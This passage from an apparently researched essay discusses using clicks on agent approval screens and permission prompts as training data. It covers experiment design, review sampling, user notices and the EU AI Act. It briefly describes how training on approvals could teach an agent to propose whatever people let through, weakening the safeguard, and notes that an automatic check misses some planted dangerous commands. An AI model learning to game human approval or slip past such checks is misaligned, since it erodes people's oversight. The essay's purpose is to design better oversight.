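All of these designs work better if the log shows what people were responding to. For each response, a developer could store the version of the screen, the text it displayed, the available buttons, which one was highlighted, how long the person took and how many prompts they had already answered that session. A learning algorithm could then account for the options each person had and wouldn't treat a missing edit button as a refusal to edit. Response times could help identify approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the prompt. A long delay is less informative, because the person may have been away from the screen.

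Most of this takes little space to store, but the displayed text may include private emails or passwords. A company could instead save the screen's version number and a list of the fields shown, then reconstruct the rest from data it already holds. It would still need to keep that data for as long as it wanted to interpret the clicks.

Even with a complete log, the developer has to assign screens at random to isolate their effect, because other things can vary along with the screen. Phone and laptop users differ in more than their screens, and a company may release a new layout in the same week as a new model.

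To test how the interface affects training, a developer could collect 5,000 proposed actions from one version of an agent, in a test environment where approving them does no harm. It would randomly assign each reviewer to see either a short description of the action or a screen organised around the consequence, like the one Hossain and colleagues tested. Each proposal would go to one reviewer from each group. The developer would then fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on each group's verdicts, with the same method and settings. Specialists who don't know which model they are judging would compare how the two handle new tasks. They would see the full record and take as long as they need.

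Several details matter:

- Each reviewer should keep the same screen throughout. Someone who sees the consequence on every second prompt may start looking for it on the others.
- The specialists shouldn't use either of the two screens, because Bansal and colleagues found that each feedback format did best in the test that matched it.
- A third model should train on randomly shuffled verdicts. On eBay, shuffled star ratings worked as well as real ones, so a gain after training doesn't prove that the verdicts taught the model anything.
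- The developer should compare the screens for equal reviewing time as well as for equal numbers of verdicts. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about twice as long with the consequence screen as with the short description.

If one model acts unsafely in 10% of new tasks and the other in 7%, the specialists must judge about 1,350 tasks per model in the final evaluation to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The developer should also repeat each training run several times, since two runs on identical data can produce different models.

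Nobody appears to have published an experiment that carries out all of these steps with approval screens for a language model. Hossain and colleagues did not train a model; Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler's two sets of feedback covered different sentences; and Bansal and colleagues trained on feedback from GPT-3.5.

A company could run a simpler version on its live product, but it should compare only layouts that it considers equally safe for customers. It could also choose at random which drafts to ask about. It would then know each draft's chance of being chosen, which helps with inverse-probability weighting, though people could still decline to answer.

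### Should permission clicks enter training at all?

Permission prompts exist to stop harmful actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agents it examined ask people to approve actions as they happen. It calls users who face dozens of prompts in a single task "OK-button machines".

One reason to keep these clicks out of training is that most of them contain little information. Another is that training on them teaches the agent to propose whatever people let through, which weakens the prompt as a safeguard.

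But refusals are among the few direct records of what people won't allow. An agent that never learns from them will keep proposing the same unwanted actions, and the extra prompts will add to people's fatigue. Wang and colleagues argue that people have to take part in security decisions because requests are often ambiguous and only the user knows what they meant. A considered refusal is valuable training data for the same reason.

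It is also hard to keep the clicks from affecting training. If a developer ignores the clicks but rewards finished tasks, a refusal that stops the agent from finishing still lowers its reward. If the developer instead discards every task that contains a refusal, the agent receives no penalty for proposing something unacceptable, much as Composer received none for invalid tool calls. A better option is to keep those tasks and have someone else judge the result.

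A compromise is to train only on permission decisions that specialists have reviewed with the full record. Choosing these decisions at random would waste most of the specialists' time. Suppose an agent makes a million requests, 1,000 of them dangerous, and an automatic check flags 89% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the safe ones. The 89% is the share of planted commands that Anthropic's check flagged, and the 1% is invented.

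| Requests that specialists review | Number reviewed | Dangerous requests among them |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10,880 | About 11 |
| Everything the check flags | 10,880 | 890 |

Reviewing the flagged cases at two minutes each would take about 360 hours. Training only on those cases would teach the agent nothing about the 110 dangerous requests that the check missed. These make up about one in 9,000 of the remaining requests, so even a large random sample would include only a few. The specialists would also need to understand the user's intentions, which may not be in the record.

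For most developers, the sensible default is to leave raw permission clicks out of the reward and use reviewed cases instead. Edits and comments on finished work are a better source of everyday training data, because people give them while trying to get the result they want.

### Telling people what their clicks do

Someone who clicks "Allow" may mean only to approve one command, while the company records the click as an example for future models to follow. Telling people this lets them decide whether to take part, but it may also change their answers. Someone who wants shorter emails might start rejecting every long draft, even ones they would otherwise have sent. Someone answering a permission prompt might refuse a harmless command just to discourage one of the model's habits.

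Some evidence suggests that people respond to what they think a system is learning. The MIT researchers found that Sophie's trainers changed how they gave rewards as their idea of the robot changed, and concluded that a learner should make its state visible. But more information does not always improve feedback. When Cederborg and colleagues told people that the learner would take silence as approval, the feedback became less useful. In another experiment, trainers who were shown a measure of the agent's performance concentrated their feedback on a narrower range of situations than other trainers did. The researchers thought this was because people try to improve whatever measure they are shown.

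None of these experiments tested a training notice in a commercial product. A company could show the notice to every user, randomly vary only its wording or position, and check whether the answers change. It could also ask the two questions separately, with "Run this command" and an optional "Suggest this kind of command again". Fewer people would answer the second question, but those who did would know that their answer was about future suggestions.

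Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers will have to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls "feedback loops", and address any such loops with suitable measures. These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "Digital Omnibus" amendments move the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary email or coding assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk category. The article doesn't define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether it covers a fixed model that a company regularly replaces with a version retrained on users' responses.
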